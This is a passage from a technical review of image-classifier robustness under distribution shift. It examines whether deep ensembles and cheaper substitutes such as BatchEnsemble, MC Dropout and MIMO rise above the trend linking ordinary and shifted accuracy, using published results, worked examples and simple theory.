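- Sometimes there was no clear relation.

The same networks' ordinary and shifted accuracies lay almost perfectly on a line for the usual shifted versions of ImageNet, but not for the other datasets. Ordinary accuracy was still the best predictor of shifted accuracy that Wenzel and colleagues could compute without shifted data. They never saw shifted accuracy fall systematically as ordinary accuracy rose.

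Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases where accuracy under shift falls as ordinary accuracy rises. They argue that earlier surveys missed these cases because of how the models in those surveys were chosen. On Camelyon17, they retrained only the last layer of ten networks that differed in their pretraining seed, for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, further retraining slightly raised ordinary accuracy and lowered accuracy at the new hospital. This pattern disappeared when they plotted all ten networks together after a fixed amount of retraining, because the networks differed so much from one another.

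They also found falling trends, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets. Misleading features can produce such trends. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data can too.

### Tests from 2025

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained between 944 and 4,200 vision models per image dataset, from older convolutional networks to transformers. The table gives the ordinary correlation between the two accuracies on probit axes, and the rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models:

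| Dataset | Shift | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | photos, paintings and cartoons to sketches | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| VLCS | three photo collections to a fourth | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Terra Incognita | three wildlife camera sites to a fourth | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Chest X-rays | four hospital systems to a fifth | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Camelyon17 | to hospital 4 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Camelyon17 | to hospital 5 | 0.80 | 0.48 |

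These are correlations, so only their squares are comparable with the R² values above. The 0.80 for hospital 5, for example, corresponds to an R² of 0.64.

The rank correlations are mostly much lower. A few very weak models that do badly on both tests can produce a high ordinary correlation, even if the better models rank differently on each. The rank correlation is probably the better guide for ensembling, where the choice is often between models whose ordinary accuracies are only a point or two apart.

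Salaudeen and colleagues then searched for groups of shifted images on which the trend reverses. They used some of the models to choose the images and others to check the result. Among the 71,433 shifted chest X-rays, they found 55,000 on which models with higher ordinary accuracy tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.46. Random selections of the same size kept the strong positive correlation. For PACS, the largest group with a clear reversal had only 250 of the 3,929 sketches. In the published abstract, they conclude that the overall trend "can be an artifact" of pooling different kinds of images. An ensemble could therefore gain accuracy on a whole test set while losing it on a large part, though the experiment doesn't show whether this happens.

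Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a shift with a strong positive trend is a poor test of whether models rely on misleading features.

Vision-language models, which learn from images and text as CLIP does, didn't show the reversal. When Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues used them without further training, the two accuracies stayed positively correlated even on the selected images. The lowest correlation for each image dataset was between 0.62 and 1.00. The researchers caution that this isn't evidence of robustness, because the models may have seen these public datasets in training, or both test sets may be equally unfamiliar to the models.

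On ImageNet, the strength of the trend still depends on the shift. In *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025), which covers networks pretrained on unlabelled images, ImageNet accuracy correlates at 0.99 with accuracy on ImageNetV2, but only at about 0.6 with accuracy on renditions, sketches and the deliberately difficult photographs of ImageNet-A. According to *LAION-C* (2025), the older shifted test sets have also become easier for models trained on huge web collections.

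*CNS-Bench* (2025) uses newer shifts that vary continuously in strength, and accuracy under these shifts is also correlated with ordinary accuracy. Larger networks are more accurate under the shifts, but this seems to be because their ordinary accuracy is higher. In the DeiT3 family of transformers, the correlation between size and shifted accuracy is −0.358 after adjusting for ordinary accuracy, so the larger networks do no better than the trend predicts.

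## Whether ensembles rise above the trend (Abe and colleagues, 2022)

When a larger network is more accurate under shift, the gain is usually no bigger than its higher ordinary accuracy predicts. Many researchers expected deep ensembles to exceed that prediction, because an ensemble combines several different predictions for the same image. Abe and colleagues tested this by plotting hundreds of ensembles alongside single networks, and found that the ensembles followed the same trend between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift.

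### The diversity hypothesis

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues made the basic argument that members of an ensemble learn to give much the same answers near the training data, but nothing makes them agree far from that data. Their predictions there should spread out, which makes the average suitably less confident. *Deep Ensembles: A Loss Landscape Perspective* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) attributes this diversity to separately trained networks reaching distinct solutions, whereas methods that need less compute explore only small variations around one solution.

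The best-known experimental support is *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* by Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019). They compared several methods on shifted data and found that deep ensembles best preserved both accuracy and calibration. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that when it assigns 80% confidence to images, it is right on about 80% of them.

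Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, repeated the CIFAR-10 part of that comparison with slightly smaller networks and ensembles, and their results closely match the originals. On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, a single ResNet-18 classified 55.8% of the images correctly and an ensemble of four classified 57.5%. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 32 points for the single network and 21 for the ensemble.

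The ensemble was also more accurate on the ordinary test set (95.2% versus 94.1%), so its lead under shift does not prove that it is especially robust. Abe and colleagues therefore asked whether ensembles have effective robustness, meaning higher accuracy under shift than the trend among single models would predict.

### The single models and the ensembles

For single models, Abe and colleagues collected the 78 standard ImageNet models from the survey by Taori and colleagues and 137 CIFAR-10 networks trained by Miller and colleagues. The CIFAR-10 networks cover 32 architectures, with two to five seeds each.

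Abe and colleagues built ensembles from five copies each of ten CIFAR-10 architectures, including ResNet-18, VGG-11 and DenseNet-121, and three ImageNet architectures (AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101). The copies of each architecture differed only in their random seed. Leaving out one copy at a time gives five ensembles of four networks per architecture, or 50 for CIFAR-10 and 15 for ImageNet.

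The full comparison has 380 CIFAR-10 ensembles and 274 ImageNet ensembles. Subtracting the homogeneous ones leaves about 330 and 259 heterogeneous ensembles, so the line for ensembles is fitted mostly to mixtures of architectures.

The single models range from AlexNet to the best standard models of 2019, so an ensemble of ResNet-50s can be compared with many single networks of similar accuracy. The averaging experiment by D'Amour and colleagues included no such networks.

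### Accuracy on the natural shifts

Abe and colleagues plotted error on the ordinary test set against error on CINIC-10 and ImageNetV2, and the ensembles lay among the single models. They then fitted one line to the single models and another to the ensembles. The table gives the share of variation that each line explains (R²) for the error rate and for three measures of predicted probabilities:

| Measure | CIFAR-10, single models | CIFAR-10, ensembles | ImageNet, single models | ImageNet, ensembles |
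|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.883 | 0.848 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.864 | 0.896 | 0.984 | 0.991 |
| Brier score | 0.890 | 0.873 | 0.985 | 0.991 |
| Calibration error (rESCE) | 0.632 | 0.801 | 0.090 | 0.113 |

Abe and colleagues summarise the accuracy result as every line having R above 0.84, with coefficients that differ by at most 1% between lines. The 0.84 appears to be R² rather than R, which would mean the fits are better than the summary suggests. The paper also lists only 54 single models for the CIFAR-10 fit, not 137, and doesn't explain the difference.

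The coefficients need some interpretation. For ImageNetV2, they are 0.105 for single models and 0.101 for ensembles. These can't be slopes, since shifted error rises by about one point for each point of ordinary error. They are probably intercepts, the shifted error that a line predicts for a model with no ordinary errors. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted in 2019 supports this. Rewritten in terms of errors, it becomes

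shifted error = 1.11 × ordinary error + 9.2 points,

and 9.2 is close to the 10.1 and 10.5 points here. So the "1%" is a difference of at most one percentage point between two intercepts, and nothing in the published figures directly compares the slopes.

For CIFAR-10, the intercepts are 2.9 points for single models and 3.9 for ensembles. The appendix prints the same fits for CINIC-10 and CIFAR-10.1, so one set must be a copying error. The figures probably belong to CIFAR-10.1, where the line from Recht and colleagues has an intercept of 3.7 points. They don't suit CINIC-10, where an ensemble of VGG-11 networks has an error of 32.1%, compared with 6.6% on CIFAR-10. A line through that point with an intercept of 3.9 would be so steep that a model with 25% error on CIFAR-10 would have an error above 100% on CINIC-10. The conclusion for CINIC-10 therefore depends on the plot, where the two groups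 visibly overlap.

### How large an advantage the test could miss

Abe and colleagues don't test whether the two lines differ, but the standard errors they report allow a rough calculation. If the two fits were independent, the difference between their intercepts would have a standard error of about

$$\sqrt{0.6^2+0.2^2}\approx 0.6 \text{ points on CIFAR-10.1},\qquad \sqrt{0.2^2+0.1^2}\approx 0.2 \text{ points on ImageNetV2}.$$

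The ensembles' intercept is one point worse than the single models' on CIFAR-10.1 but 0.4 points better on ImageNetV2. Both differences are close to the threshold for statistical significance at the 95% level, which is about 1.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 0.4 on ImageNetV2.

If an ensemble is 1.5 points more accurate than its members on ImageNet, the trend line predicts a gain of about 1.7 points on ImageNetV2. An extra 0.4 points would be roughly a quarter of that gain. The experiment makes a large extra gain from diversity very unlikely on this shift, but it could have missed a small one.

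The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it uses the regression line at zero ordinary error, where there are no models and the line is less certain than in the middle of the data. It is also too optimistic, because the ensembles aren't independent. Any two ensembles of the same architecture share three of their four members, so the 15 ordinary ImageNet ensembles come from only 15 networks of three types. Three architectures are too few to tell whether diversity helps only some architectures.

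Another drawback of ImageNetV2's mild shift is that almost all models trained only on ImageNet stay on the trend line, including networks that are far more robust to corruptions. The test is precise, but it may be hard for any method to pass.

Abe and colleagues also plotted results for brightness, contrast, fog and Gaussian noise from ImageNet-C, each at severities 1, 3 and 5. At high severities, the single models scatter widely instead of following a clear line, and the ensembles overlap heavily with them. Abe and colleagues infer from this that the ensembles' lack of extra robustness doesn't depend on whatever produces the line. The overlap is reasonable evidence against a large ensemble advantage, but an advantage of a few points could go unnoticed among such scattered models.

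### Log-likelihood, Brier score and calibration

Many of the reported advantages of ensembles concern the predicted probabilities, not just the top answer, so Abe and colleagues repeated the comparison with measures that use those probabilities.

The negative log-likelihood is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability a model gives to the correct class. It is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5 and 4.6 for 0.01, so a confident mistake costs a great deal. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the right answer:

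$$B = \sum_{c}\left(p_c-\mathbb{1}[c=y]\right)^2.$$

If a model assigns probability 0.7 to the correct class and 0.2 and 0.1 to two wrong ones, the score is 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14. Lower is better for both measures.

As with accuracy, models with better log-likelihood on the ordinary test set tended to have better log-likelihood under shift. The trend was more curved than the one for accuracy, but ensembles and single models both followed it. An ensemble's better log-likelihood under shift was about what one would expect from a single network with equally good log-likelihood on the ordinary test set.

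The results for calibration are harder to interpret. The standard measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups. For single models, this error on the ordinary test set says little about the error under shift, so there is no trend for ensembles to beat. Abe and colleagues therefore relied on a version that squares the gaps before averaging:

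$$\mathrm{rESCE}=\sqrt{\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\left(\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\right)^2},$$

where *B*ₘ is a group of predictions, *n* is the number of images, and acc and conf are the group's accuracy and average confidence.

On CIFAR-10, this version shows a trend, and ensembles follow it. On ImageNet, the models form two separate groups by architecture, and a line through all of them explains only about a tenth of the variation. The abstract doesn't mention calibration separately, but the introduction lists it among the measures on which ensembles follow "the same deterministic relationship" as single models. That wording is too strong for ImageNet, where the results show only that ensembles were no better calibrated under shift than single models with similar calibration on unshifted data.

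The appendix also reports an exception, in which ensembles showed some effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1 by the standard measure. On the other two pairs of test sets, most ensembles overlapped with single models.

### Heterogeneous ensembles and cheaper substitutes

An ensemble of four copies of one architecture may not be diverse enough to rise above the trend. Abe and colleagues therefore sorted the single models into groups of similar ordinary accuracy and drew four at random from a group for each ensemble. The members then differed in architecture and sometimes in training method, but none was much less accurate than the others. These heterogeneous ensembles fell on the same line.

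Abe and colleagues built their ensembles only from standard models that already lay near the trend line, so their experiment doesn't show what happens when one member is unusually robust. They also drew members at random from the group, so the experiment doesn't show how well a deliberately chosen mixture would do.

Researchers have also developed substitutes that imitate an ensemble with little more than one network:

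- **MC Dropout** switches off a random selection of a network's units, makes a prediction, and repeats this several times. The final prediction is the average.
- **MIMO** (multiple-input multiple-output) trains one network to classify several images at once. At test time, the user supplies several copies of the same image and averages the outputs.
- **BatchEnsemble** stores one shared set of weights, and each member rescales them with a small set of numbers of its own.

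Abe and colleagues report that MC Dropout, MIMO and BatchEnsemble are not effectively robust. They have less evidence for this than for their claim about full ensembles. On ImageNet they tested two MC Dropout and ten MIMO models, all based on a ResNet-50, and on CIFAR-10 they tested three of each. The main text includes BatchEnsemble in the claim, but the appendix counts no BatchEnsemble models, so the study shows no evidence for that part.

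### An ensemble and a wider network, image by image

Two models can have the same average score and still do well on different images. If diversity gave ensembles a special ability, one might expect them to improve on images where a larger single network doesn't. Abe and colleagues checked this with four ResNet-18s and a WideResNet-18-4, a single network of similar depth with wider layers. The two are very well matched:

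| Model | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10.1 accuracy | CIFAR-10 Brier score | CIFAR-10.1 Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four ResNet-18s | 94.26% | 86.10% | 0.084 | 0.210 |
| WideResNet-18-4 | 94.28% | 86.26% | 0.084 | 0.210 |

For every test image, Abe and colleagues measured how much an ensemble of four networks and a single wider network each improved the Brier score over one ResNet-18. The two models' improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 (in distribution) and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1 (shifted), so both models helped on largely the same images.

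A second comparison, between four VGG-11s and the same WideResNet, gave lower correlations of 0.62 on CIFAR-10 and 0.61 on CINIC-10, according to the conference version by Abe and colleagues. The WideResNet was about a point more accurate on both test sets, so this pair was also less well matched.

Part of any such correlation arises because both improvements are calculated by subtracting the same single network's score. If that network does badly on an image by chance, both the ensemble and the wider network appear to improve on it. Even if the three models' scores were unrelated and equally variable, the two improvements would have a correlation of 0.5.

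Abe and colleagues dealt with this by adding controls. They compared two ensembles with each other, and two single models with each other, measuring every improvement against the same baseline network. The pattern for an ensemble and a wider network looked much like those in the controls, and a statistical test found no difference between them in any of the comparisons. The test was less sensitive on the small CIFAR-10.1 set, where its statistic had to exceed 0.15 to count as a difference, compared with 0.031 on CINIC-10.

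The accuracies of the control models show how much individual pairs can vary. An ensemble of GoogLeNets scored 93.7% on CIFAR-10 and 69.1% on CINIC-10, while the WideResNet-18-4 scored 94.3% and 68.8%. The ensemble was therefore slightly better under shift despite being worse on the ordinary test. But on CIFAR-10.1, an ensemble of VGG-11s scored half a point lower than a smaller WideResNet, despite scoring about a point higher on CIFAR-10. Someone who had tested only one of these pairs could have reported that ensembles are more robust than single networks, or that they are less robust.

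### Disagreement when members are equally unsure

The diversity hypothesis also predicts that ensemble members will disagree more on shifted images, and they do. But this might simply be because shifted images are harder. Each member's prediction is less confident on a hard image, and less confident networks tend to give more varied answers, whether or not the image comes from a new distribution.

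To separate the two, Abe and colleagues measured a prediction's uncertainty as

$$U(f)=1-\sum_c p_c^2,$$

which is 0 if one class gets all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. The uncertainty of an ensemble then splits exactly into two parts:

$$U(\bar f)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(f)}_{\text{diversity}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[U(f)]}_{\text{members' average uncertainty}}.$$

Here are two invented images with two classes and two members:

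| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Average | Members' uncertainty | Diversity | Ensemble's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred cat | 0.6 cat | 0.6 cat | 0.6 cat | 0.48 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Unusual cat | 0.9 cat | 0.3 cat | 0.6 cat | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.48 |

The ensemble is equally unsure about the blurred cat and the unusual cat. Each member on its own is unsure about the blurred cat, but much of the uncertainty about the unusual cat comes from disagreement between members. If distribution shift had a special effect on diversity, members should disagree more on shifted images than on ordinary images with the same average member uncertainty.

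Ensembles rarely rose above the trend. Abe and colleagues compared ensemble diversity on ordinary and shifted images at each level of member uncertainty, using ensembles of five models and all thirteen architectures. In their main examples, diversity differed by only about 1%. They also shuffled the ordinary and shifted images together a hundred times to see what differences chance alone would produce, and many of the observed differences were no larger. A few differences were sizeable, such as for DenseNet-169 on CIFAR-10 images with the strongest Gaussian noise, but these were not consistent across architectures or corruptions.

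Abe and colleagues used a Gaussian process, a statistical model known for good uncertainty estimates, to show that the result isn't inevitable. They fitted it to 25 points between 0 and 5, then had it predict values between −5 and 0. The part of its uncertainty that corresponds to diversity was clearly higher in the unfamiliar region, even when the estimated noise was the same. The ensembles don't behave this way, and Abe and colleagues warn against treating disagreement between members as a clean measure of how unfamiliar an image is.

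Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found a similar pattern with five ResNet-50s and a different task, spotting images whose class was absent from training. At equal member uncertainty, diversity was about the same for familiar and unfamiliar classes, though slightly higher on a collection of textures. Diversity was also poor at detecting unfamiliar images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, it accepted 79% of the unfamiliar ones on average, compared with 62% for a single network's uncertainty and 57% for the members' average uncertainty.

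Averaging the members' uncertainty did detect unfamiliar images better than a single network, and Xia and Bouganis explain this without assuming any special sensitivity to shift. Detecting an unfamiliar image is a classification task, and averaging partly cancels the different mistakes the members make on it. The same reasoning fits the results on accuracy. An ensemble needs diversity to improve on its members, both in distribution and under shift, but the evidence goes against the idea that diversity becomes more useful under shift than the members' own uncertainty would suggest.

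### What Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembles for

Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network, including on shifted data. An ensemble requires more training runs but no new design, whereas finding a single larger network that matches it isn't always easy. They suggest that the choice between the two should usually depend on practical matters such as the computation available for training and use. They also warn against assuming that an ensemble has solved its members' robustness problems.

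Abe and colleagues limit these conclusions to neural networks. They suspect that their results depend on the ensemble members being large enough to fit the training data almost perfectly. Random forests and other ensembles of weak learners may behave differently.

### Forcing the members to disagree

If diversity were the main source of an ensemble's strength, training the members to disagree should make the ensemble stronger. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* with about 600 ensembles. They trained the members of each ensemble together and changed the objective to reward either disagreement or agreement. They measured disagreement in several ways, including the variance of the probabilities that members give to the correct class.

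The effect depended on the size of the networks. Ensembles of very small networks, such as ResNet-8, improved when the objective rewarded disagreement. Ensembles of ResNet-18s and other large networks got worse, because the members lost more accuracy than the extra diversity could make up for. Rewarding agreement did not harm large networks and sometimes helped them.

Abe and colleagues trace this to the many images that a large network classifies correctly with high confidence. If all four members give the right class a probability of 0.99, they can disagree only if at least one gives it a lower probability. A small network is confident and correct less often, so its predictions can change more without getting worse.

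Diversity can also come without this drawback, for instance from combining architectures. In one study of over 1,000 ensembles built from a pool of 304 networks, mixed ensembles did slightly better than uniform ones. Using more powerful networks helped far more, even though such networks disagree less. These results are mainly about how to build an accurate ensemble and bear on effective robustness only indirectly, but they make it less likely that the ensembles in the 2022 comparison stayed on the trend line only because nobody had tried to make their members disagree.

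### BatchEnsemble against deep ensembles

In January 2026, Zamyatin and colleagues supplied the test of BatchEnsemble that was missing from the 2022 study. In each layer, BatchEnsemble multiplies a shared weight matrix *W*, entry by entry, with a simple matrix made from two lists of numbers that belong to member *i*:

$$W_i = W\circ r_i s_i^{\top}.$$

A BatchEnsemble of four has 11.22 million parameters, barely more than the 11.17 million of a single ResNet-18, while a deep ensemble of four has 44.71 million. The saving in training time was smaller. When every member was trained on every image, BatchEnsemble took 61 minutes, compared with 75 for the deep ensemble and 15 for one network.

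These are the average accuracies over five seeds, with each method's change relative to the single network in logits:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, severity 5 | Change on CIFAR-10 | Change on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ResNet-18 | 94.1% | 55.8% | – | – |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 57.5% | +0.22 | +0.07 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 54.7% | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| MC Dropout | 93.6% | 57.8% | −0.09 | +0.08 |

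BatchEnsemble was no more accurate than a single network on either test set, and its members barely differed. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of disagreement, was 0.037 on ordinary images and 0.176 on corrupted ones for the deep ensemble, but 0.002 and 0.008 for BatchEnsemble. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, BatchEnsemble's members had nearly identical weights and almost always gave the same answers. BatchEnsemble's results are therefore weak evidence about what diversity can do. Zamyatin and colleagues note that the inventors of BatchEnsemble got better results with larger networks and much longer training.

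The deep ensemble gained 1.7 percentage points under corruption and 1.1 on the ordinary test, but in logits its gain under corruption was only about a third as large. If it had gained 0.22 logits on the corrupted images, as it did on the ordinary test, it would have reached about 61% accuracy on them instead of 57.5%. It is unclear whether 57.5% is below the trend, because that would take a set of single models to define, and some CIFAR-10 corruptions have no linear trend. These figures show no sign of an extra gain from diversity.

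MC Dropout, the odd case, was less accurate than a single network on ordinary images but two points more accurate on corrupted ones, a difference larger than the margins of error. If accuracy on corrupted images rises with accuracy on ordinary ones, MC Dropout must lie above a trend line drawn through that single network. The comparison covers only one architecture and one baseline, so the advantage could still fall within the normal scatter of single models, but it fits poorly with the 2022 finding that MC Dropout follows the trend.

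### Transformers on ImageNet-C

The ensembles in the 2022 study consisted mostly of convolutional networks. Gabetni, Curci and colleagues (2025), in *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers*, report results for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Their deep ensemble has three members, each of which they pretrained separately on ImageNet-21K and then fine-tuned on ImageNet:

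| Test set | Single transformer | Ensemble of three | Gain in points | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80.7% | 82.2% | 1.5 | 0.10 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 1 | 70.4% | 73.1% | 2.7 | 0.13 |
| Severity 2 | 63.3% | 66.6% | 3.3 | 0.14 |
| Severity 3 | 56.6% | 60.4% | 3.9 | 0.16 |
| Severity 4 | 45.1% | 49.5% | 4.4 | 0.18 |
| Severity 5 | 32.0% | 36.0% | 4.0 | 0.18 |

Averaging clearly helped on corrupted images, and on either scale it helped more than on ordinary images. At the highest severities, the gain in logits was almost 1.8 times the gain on ordinary images. These figures are consistent with both the special robustness that the diversity hypothesis predicts and a steep trend through single models.

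Gabetni and colleagues don't estimate such a trend, but the survey by Taori and colleagues gives a rough idea of its slope. In the survey, mean accuracy on corrupted images rises by about 1.1 logits per ImageNet logit from AlexNet to ResNet-50, and by about 1.7 from ResNet-50 to EfficientNet-B5. Averaged over all severities, the transformer ensemble gained about 1.5 logits per ImageNet logit, between the two slopes. The comparison is approximate because the survey used a somewhat different set of corruptions and no transformers of this kind, but it gives no reason to think that the ensemble is above the trend.

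Two other methods from the same experiments look more robust than their ImageNet accuracy suggests. A MIMO transformer was slightly less accurate than the single network on ImageNet (80.6%) but two points more accurate on ImageNet-C, averaged over severities. Gabetni and colleagues also designed an ensemble that removes some of a transformer's attention heads in several ways and merges the resulting networks into one. This ensemble was a point less accurate than the deep ensemble on ImageNet but slightly more accurate on ImageNet-C at severities 4 and 5.

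Averaging may not be the cause in either case. MIMO changes how the network learns as well as how it predicts. The pruned networks were trained further on randomly distorted images, and a single pruned network was already 1.5 points more accurate on ImageNet-C than the original transformer, with the same ImageNet accuracy. Only the deep ensemble changes the number of networks without changing how they are trained.

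## Why averaging networks resembles enlarging one

In most experiments so far, averaging raised accuracy on both ordinary and shifted images, and the ensembles followed much the same trend as single networks. A short proof partly explains this by showing that averaging improves some scores on every test set. It is harder to explain why the accuracy gains on ordinary and shifted images stay in their usual proportion, and the available theories cover only simplified models.

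### Jensen's inequality

A function is convex if its graph curves upwards like a bowl. By Jensen's inequality, the value of a convex function at the average of several points is at most the average of its values there. The log loss, −ln *p*, is convex in the probability *p* of the correct class. An ensemble's log loss on an image is therefore never higher than its members' average log loss.

For the Brier score, one can calculate the gain exactly. Let *e*ᵢ be the list of differences between member *i*'s predicted probabilities and the right answer, and let *ē* be the average of these lists. Then

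$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\|e_i\|^2=\|\bar e\|^2+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\|e_i-\bar e\|^2.$$

The cross terms vanish because deviations from an average add up to zero. The left side is the members' average Brier score, and the first term on the right is the ensemble's score. The last term is the variance of the predictions, which equals the gain from averaging. Abe and colleagues derive this in an appendix, though their main text has the sign reversed.

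Here is an example with two classes:

| | Probability of true class | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Member 2 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Average of the two scores | – | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Ensemble | 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

Each member's probability is 0.2 away from the average for both classes, so the variance is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, which equals the difference between 0.26 and 0.18. Member 1 alone still beats the ensemble. This is consistent with the proof, which compares the ensemble with the average member, not the best one.

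The variance does not depend on which class is correct. If the other class were correct, the members' average Brier score would be 1.06 and the ensemble's 0.98, again a gain of 0.08. One could therefore measure this gain on shifted images without labels. The gain in log loss, however, is 0.04 if the first class is correct and 0.29 if the second is. Averaging can reduce log loss much more on images that the members get wrong. Such images are more common under shift, so a larger gain in log loss there does not by itself show that ensembles are especially robust.

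Jensen's inequality applies to every image separately, so it holds on any test set, however large the shift. But it doesn't determine the ratio between the gains on two test sets. Members could agree on every ordinary image and disagree on every shifted one, or the reverse. In experiments, Abe and colleagues found similar variance on ordinary and shifted images when the members were equally unsure about them. On such images, the average gain in Brier score must also be about the same.

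In their later paper on diversity, Abe and colleagues write an ensemble's loss as the average loss of its members minus a gap that grows as the members' predictions spread out. Forcing members to disagree can therefore raise the ensemble's loss if it makes each member worse.

### Why accuracy can fall

Accuracy depends only on which class has the highest predicted probability. An image's accuracy score jumps from 0 to 1 when the correct class becomes the top prediction, and a function with such a jump is not convex. Averaging can therefore improve the Brier score and still lower accuracy.

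Majority voting shows how. Suppose a task has two classes, and three members make independent mistakes, each being right with probability *p*. At least two of them are right with probability

$$p^3+3p^2(1-p).$$

If three ensemble members make independent errors, their majority vote is right 64.8% of the time when each member is right 60% of the time, but only 35.2% of the time when each is right 40% of the time. Voting would therefore improve accuracy on an ordinary test set where each member is 60% accurate and reduce it on a shifted test set where each is 40% accurate.

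On a real test set, some images are harder than others. A majority vote over a very large ensemble of networks trained with different seeds gets an image right if more than half of all training runs would. Suppose half the images are easy, with 90% of runs getting them right, and the other half are hard, with 40% getting them right. The average network scores 65%, but the vote scores 50% because it gets every hard image wrong.

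Voting can raise the error rate above the members' average, but never to more than twice that average, because the vote is wrong only on images where at least half the members are wrong. *How many classifiers do we need?* (2024) reviews this bound. An ensemble can come close to it. If 51% of the members are wrong on a fifth of the images and all are right on the rest, the members' average error is 10.2% and the vote's error is 20%.

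*When are ensembles really effective?* (2023) defines a condition, called competence, that guarantees an ensemble's majority vote is at least as accurate as its average member. An ensemble is competent if, for every size of majority, correct majorities up to that size are at least as common as wrong ones. According to the paper, the condition holds broadly in practice. However, it applies to one test set at a time, so an ensemble could be competent on ordinary photographs but not on blurred ones.

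With many classes, the correct one can win with far less than half of the votes. Suppose there are ten classes and three members, each right 40% of the time, with mistakes spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. Two or more members are right on 35.2% of the images. On another 38.4%, one member is right and the other two give different wrong answers. Breaking these ties at random gives the right answer on a third of them, or 12.8% of all images. Voting therefore raises accuracy from 40% to 48%.

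This helps explain how averaging could work on the stress tests of D'Amour and colleagues, where single networks often classified far less than half of the images correctly. But real mistakes aren't spread evenly across the wrong classes, and those networks often gave the same wrong answer. If every mistaken member in the example chose the same wrong class, accuracy would fall to 35.2%, as it does with two classes.

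### The Gaussian model of Miller and colleagues

Miller and colleagues describe a simple setting in which ordinary and shifted accuracy must fall close to a line. It makes these assumptions:

- There are two equally common classes, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1.
- The inputs of class *y* follow a normal distribution around *y*μ, with the same standard deviation σ in each of *d* dimensions.
- The shift changes μ to αμ + βΔ and σ to γσ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1.
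- A classifier answers with the sign of θᵀ*x*, and its weights θ depend only on the training data.

The classifier is right when *y*θᵀ*x* is positive. This quantity is normal with mean θᵀμ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, so the ordinary accuracy is

$$\mathrm{acc}_1=\Phi\left(\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sigma\|\theta\|}\right).$$

Putting in the shifted mean and standard deviation gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2)=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1)+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\|\theta\|}.$$

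Without the last term, this would be an exact line on probit axes with slope α/γ. The last term depends on the angle between θ and Δ. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly at right angles to a given one, so the term is small. With probability at least 1 − δ, its size is at most

$$\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{d}}.$$

Suppose α/γ is 0.7, β/(γσ) is 0.5 and there are 100,000 dimensions. A classifier with 90% ordinary accuracy should get 81.5% under shift, and with 95% probability its accuracy under shift is within about a tenth of a percentage point of that. With 100 dimensions, the gap could be nearly four points.

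The result covers any linear classifier computed from the training data, and that includes an average of linear classifiers. Averaging the members' scores θᵢᵀ*x* gives a linear classifier whose weights are the average of the θᵢ. Suppose each member's weights consist of one unit along μ and one unit in a random direction of its own, at right angles to μ and to the other members' random parts. In an average of four, the shared part keeps its full length while the random part shrinks to half a unit. If μ is 1.5σ long and the slope is again 0.7, the accuracies are:

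| | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One member | 85.6% | 77.1% |
| Average of four | 91.0% | 82.6% |

A single classifier with half a unit of random error would have the same two accuracies, so reducing the error to that level by averaging or by better training gives the same point on the line.

The model is much simpler than image classification, and Miller and colleagues did not intend it to describe real images. It covers averaged scores, whereas deep ensembles usually average probabilities. Its line always passes through 50% on both axes, unlike the fitted lines for ImageNet. In simulations, nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests also followed the line, although the proof doesn't cover them.

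The line can break if the shift changes the shape of the noise. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the inputs within a class, which describes how strong the noise is in each direction. If the shift adds independent noise of variance *s*² to every dimension, the variance of a classifier's score grows by the factor

$$1+\frac{s^2\|\theta\|^2}{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta}.$$

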